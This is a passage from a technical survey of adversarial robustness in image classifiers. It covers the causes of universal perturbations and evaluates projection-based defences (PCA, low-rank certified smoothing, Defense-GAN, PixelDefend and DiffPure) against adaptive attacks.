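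### Rival causes of sharing

Independently trained networks could share directions because of their training images, their architecture, or features that they learn in common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests across the six ImageNet networks, all trained on the same data, provide some evidence that architecture affects how well perturbations transfer. A perturbation computed for VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 73% of images, and the reverse rate was 74%. The rates between CaffeNet and VGG-F, which both have eight layers, were 72% and 74%. Between less similar networks, the rates ranged from 39% to 64%. Even the lowest rate suggests that all six networks have something in common, although the 10% measured for random vectors is not quite the right baseline, because changing every value by 10 gives a vector of length about 3,900, nearly twice as long as the random vectors in that test.

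Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made universal perturbations by tuning only the frequency of a noise pattern, without using the network's weights, outputs or training data. One reason this can work is that convolution applies the same filter at every position, so apart from edge effects it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency. A filter that responds strongly to one frequency will do so in any image. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) also builds universal perturbations, using the derivatives of a hidden layer to find the input direction that changes the layer most. Such a direction can disrupt many images without containing a pattern of any particular class.

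Liu and colleagues also varied the data in their 2026 experiments. They trained a network from scratch on photographs of birds and attacked it with and without an autoencoder's search space. The median length of the perturbations fell from 1.81 without the autoencoder to about 0.6 with one trained on gradients from ImageNet photographs, and to between 0.75 and 0.8 with one trained on gradients from faces or cars. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on similar subject matter. This is evidence against a cause specific to one dataset, but all of these datasets consist of photographs, which share broad statistical properties, and the decoder had the same bias toward smooth patterns throughout.

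The benefit also varied among networks, and architecture alone doesn't explain why. It was small (from 1.63 to about 1.3) for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares instead of sliding filters over it. It was just as small for a convolutional network trained on cars, where the median fell from 3.84 to about 3.4.

Common features are harder to separate from common data, because networks learn their features from the data. The universal perturbations of 2016 moved most images into a few "dominant labels". If the shared directions are non-robust features, this could be because each perturbation contains a faint version of those classes' patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest instead that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. One could test the first explanation by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, adding only the part of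 each perturbation that lies in the shared subspace. A new network trained on those images should classify clean images correctly if the shared directions carry class information, and should fail if they only disturb the filters.

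## Projecting inputs as a defence, and what it shows about the cause

If adversarial perturbations caused errors only by moving inputs out of the subspace that contains the data, projecting every input back onto that subspace before classification would make a network robust. Testing such a defence therefore also tests this explanation of adversarial examples. If the attacker does not know about the projection, the test shows only where ordinary perturbations lie. An adaptive attack, which takes the projection into account, tests whether any small perturbation still causes errors after projection.

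### Keeping the first K principal components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed a linear version.

1. Run PCA on the training images and choose a number K of components to keep.
2. Replace each training image with its K coefficients, and train a classifier on these.
3. Convert every test input in the same way before classifying it.

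The reasoning starts from a linear classifier with score w·x + b. Component i typically moves the score by |wᵢ|√λᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight and λᵢ is the variance of the data along it. A component along which images hardly vary can influence the label only if its weight is large. The shortest adversarial perturbation points along w, so it changes the components with large weights most.

For example, suppose two components have standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 and weights of 0.2 and 10, so that each typically moves the score by 1. An image one standard deviation on the correct side along both has a score of 2, and its distance from the boundary is 2/√(0.2² + 10²), or about 0.2. Without the second component, its score is 1 and its distance from the boundary is 5. Removing that component therefore halves the score but means an attacker has to move the image 25 times as far to cross the boundary.

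Bhagoji and colleagues checked the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes, on MNIST. Many of the low-variance components did have large weights, although the first component had the largest. The table shows how often attacks on MNIST classifiers succeeded with and without the defence. The network in the table is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

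| Classifier and attack | ℓ2 length | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.5 | 99% | 2% (K = 80) |
| SVM, adaptive | 0.5 | 99% | 20% (K = 80) |
| Network, adaptive | 1.0 | 65% | 30% (K = 40) |
| Network, adaptive | 1.5 | 90% | 64% (K = 40) |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean digits by less than one percentage point in both cases. The 2% in the first row needs a random-subspace control before it can count as strong evidence that the harm lies in the discarded components, because a random 80-dimensional subspace would also discard about 90% of a perturbation's squared length.

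The adaptive attacks are more informative. A linear projection is easy to attack, because the attacker only has to project the gradient onto the retained subspace and move the input in that direction. The perturbation then passes through the defence unchanged. Bhagoji and colleagues aimed to make the attacker need a longer perturbation rather than to prevent the attack, and for the SVM the length that fooled half of the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95.

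A softer version, "anti-whitening", shrinks the low-variance coefficients instead of deleting them. It did slightly better than PCA with K = 40. On a convolutional network, however, the PCA defence offered only a marginal gain.

### The 2017 retest

Carlini and Wagner retested the defence on MNIST with the same fully connected design. They trained 26 models, using from 9 to all 784 components, and attacked each one with full knowledge of the projection. The model with 25 components was the hardest to fool. The adversarial perturbations that fooled it were, on average, nearly three times as long as those for the model with all 784.

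However, it was less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and less accurate too. An undefended convolutional network correctly classified 99.5% of clean digits, while the PCA models with more than 25 components reached at least 97%.

That comparison changes both the defence and the architecture. To keep the architecture fixed, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto the leading components, mapped it back to a 28 × 28 picture, and trained a convolutional network on the results. This network reached 99% accuracy with at least 25 components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

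This refutes the prediction that an attacker who can't use the last principal components would need a much larger perturbation. Low-variance components may still be harmful, since removing them helped the fully connected network. The two architectures may differ because the projection removes the effect of the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues describe, and a convolutional network probably has fewer of these.

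Even the threefold gain is smaller than expected from the reduction in dimension alone. For a nearly linear network with fixed weights, confining the attacker to 25 random directions out of 784 would multiply the distance by √(784/25), or 5.6. In such a network, a factor of 3 would mean that the 25 leading components held about 11% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 3% by chance. But each model learned from projected images, so it could have become more sensitive to the components that remained. The retest shows that the new networks have short perturbations within the leading components, but not that the original network's perturbations lay there.

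### Later defences based on PCA

In *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (2022), Al-Najjar and Megyeri added the control that the 2017 experiments lacked. They built fully connected networks whose first layer reduces the image to m numbers. In one version the network learns this layer. In the others the layer is fixed as either a random projection or a projection onto the first m principal components, with or without mapping back to pixels.

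The attacks were adaptive. PGD followed the gradient through the PCA layer, with 100 steps and ten random restarts. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the PCA versions were more robust than the learned and random projections under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The benefit peaked at intermediate values of m.

Random projection is a weaker control here than in a removal test because it also damages the signal. On MNIST, 103 principal components capture 95% of the variance, whereas 103 random directions capture about 13%. Images of different classes are therefore much closer together after random projection, while an attacker who knows the subspace can still place the whole perturbation inside it. Projecting onto low-frequency patterns would be a fairer control because they, like the principal components, retain most of the variation between images.

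Al-Najjar and Megyeri combined PCA with adversarial training under an ℓ∞ limit. PCA improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but made little difference to ℓ∞ attacks, which the training already covered. For convolutional networks, they recommend the version of PCA that maps inputs back to pixels, but they tested only fully connected networks, so their results don't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's.

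In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) hoped to use principal components to project inputs onto the manifold of natural images. They used Jere and colleagues' single-image PCA, removing components until the label changed. If a detector flags an image as adversarial, their defence outputs the new label. They compared this with choosing the network's second-highest class for the unaltered adversarial image. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which each method recovered the correct label on a ResNet-18.

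| Attack (strength setting) | Removing components | Second-highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 96.4% |
| PGD (0.01) | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD (0.05) | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool (0.01) | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| One-step (0.03) | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| One-step (0.5) | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about the manifold. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary, where the correct class is usually still ranked second, so choosing the second-ranked class recovers almost every label without a projection. Removing components clearly contributed more to the defence against weak PGD. Gupte and colleagues ran no adaptive attack, and they suspect that an attacker who knew about the defence could bypass it.

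Projection may suit some tasks better than it suits classification. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) studies autoencoders trained on a single class. Such a network should reconstruct members of that class well and everything else badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an input as novel. The defence applies PCA to the autoencoder's hidden code, keeping one component across channels and a small number across positions in the image. Because the projection has to preserve only one class, it can discard much more information than a classifier could.

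Lo and colleagues tested the defence on seven detectors and five datasets, against white-box and other attacks, and report consistent gains. The PCA step is differentiable, so an attacker can still compute gradients through it. But they combined the projection with adversarial training, so the gains aren't evidence that the projection works on its own.

### A certificate from low-rank representations

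Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used PCA to prove robustness instead of testing it against particular attacks. They built on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

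r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, r is 1.28σ. More noise gives a larger guaranteed radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

Projection eases this trade-off. Noise in all d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, but only about σ√m remains after projection onto m dimensions. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 principal components for each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. With the same length of noise remaining, σ can be √(1,024/200), or about 2.3, times as large as without projection. In their experiments, about half the noise that this argument allows gave a good balance.

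With a certified accuracy of at least 35% at a radius of 1.0, their network classified about 65% of clean images correctly, compared with about 50% for the best earlier smoothing method. The earlier method did better at very small radii, where the detail lost to PCA mattered more.

The certificate covers perturbations in every direction, inside or outside the subspace, so an adaptive attack can't defeat it. It holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the probabilities are estimated from random samples. But it isn't evidence that harmful directions lie outside the subspace, because the gain comes from having less noise to tolerate and a certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness. An image without a certificate may or may not have an adversarial perturbation within the radius.

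Awasthi and colleagues also certified robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but only for coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, not for pixels. Without a projection, converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by √3,072, or about 55.4. With a specially chosen projection, they could divide by 30.2 instead, because a change of at most 1 in each coefficient has an ℓ2 length of at most 30.2 after projection.

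### Projecting onto a generator's images

A curved model of the data should discard more of a perturbation than a flat subspace can. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) bases its defence on a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short code z into an image. During training, the generator learns to make realistic images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones.

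1. Train the generator on clean images.
2. For an input x, pick a random code z and reduce ‖G(z) − x‖² by gradient descent, for 200 steps.
3. Repeat from ten random starts and keep the code z* with the smallest error.
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier instead of x.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 14.1%. With the defence, the classifier's accuracy under the same attack was 98.9%, even though the attacker knew the generator and the random starts. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of backpropagating through 200 steps of gradient descent.

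Another of their results suggests that the attacks were too weak. A one-step attack with full knowledge of the defence left this classifier with 98.8% accuracy. The same attack, computed on a substitute network by an attacker without that knowledge, lowered it further, to between 91.4% and 93.1%. Extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as a sign that a defence hides its gradient instead of removing adversarial examples.

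Samangouei and colleagues also found that extra steps of gradient descent improved accuracy on clean images, but beyond a certain point reduced it on adversarial ones because the search started to reproduce parts of the perturbation. The generator can therefore produce images that contain adversarial detail, and part of the protection came from stopping the search before it reached them.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the idea behind the defence by searching for a code z whose image G(z) looked like the original digit but got a different label. Such an image is already in the generator's range, so an exact projection would return it unchanged. They concluded that the idea provides no robustness on MNIST.

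The real defence did better than an exact projection would have, because its search often fails to return to the image it started from. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran the projection normally but treated its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. This attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. That 55% is due to the inaccuracy of the projection and perhaps also to the limits of the attack.

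The same approximation worked better against PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a nearby one that is more probable under a model that predicts pixels one by one. Its developers had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, and the attack reduced this to 9%. An adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy under the same limit, and adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust. These figures are from 2018 and reflect the attacks and training methods of that time.

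### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (2022) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. It adds a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to the input, then runs the model's denoising steps to produce a clean image for the classifier. The added noise should mask the perturbation but leave the broad shapes that determine the true class.

Noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation without drowning it out. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, while a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel has a length of at most 1.7. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and its component along the perturbation's direction is typically only 0.1. A perturbation of length 1.7 is still easy to distinguish from the noise in that direction. To remove it, the denoiser must therefore separate it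 from the image content, and an adaptive attacker would look for perturbations that the denoiser keeps as content.

Such an attack is difficult because the noise differs every time, so a gradient computed from one draw may be misleading, and because the denoising chain is long. Athalye and colleagues address such problems in general by averaging the gradient over many random draws and using an approximation where exact differentiation fails. An evaluation that does neither could overestimate the defence's robustness. The results for Defense-GAN and PixelDefend can't replace an evaluation of DiffPure that uses these methods, because DiffPure uses a different generative model and doesn't search for the nearest image.

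### Why a projection might fail

A projection can fail as a defence because harmful directions lie within the space it keeps, because that space is a poor model of the data, or because an attacker can make the projection itself give the wrong result. Different experiments test these explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful directions lie within the retained space | Leave the original classifier unchanged and confine the attack to that space | Short perturbations still change the label |
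| The model of the data is poor | Use data with a known manifold, and compare an exact projection with a learned one | Only the exact projection protects |
| The attacker misleads the projection | Project the adversarial image again with a much longer search | The correct label returns |

The last explanation doesn't apply to PCA, because a linear projection involves no search that could fail. Carlini and Wagner's result for convolutional networks must therefore mean that the leading components contained harmful directions, which either were there originally or arose when the networks were trained on projected images. Attacking the original, unretrained network with and without the projection would distinguish these two cases.

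The attack within the generator's range shows that Defense-GAN would still have been vulnerable with an exact search. The images the attack found may have been either realistic digits that the classifier got wrong or unrealistic ones that a better generator would exclude. But even a perfect model of the data wouldn't guarantee a robust classifier, since Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold of their letters, which was known exactly.

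Bai and colleagues' pixel reset was never tested against an adaptive attack, but projection made fully connected networks on MNIST more robust even against several. This gain has at least two possible causes: random weights left over from the start of training, or large trained weights on useful components with little variance. Removing only the 74 or so components along which the digits never vary would separate the two. This discards almost no information about the training images, so any gain in robustness would have to come from the leftover weights. Any further gain from removing components with small but real variance would point to the trained weights.
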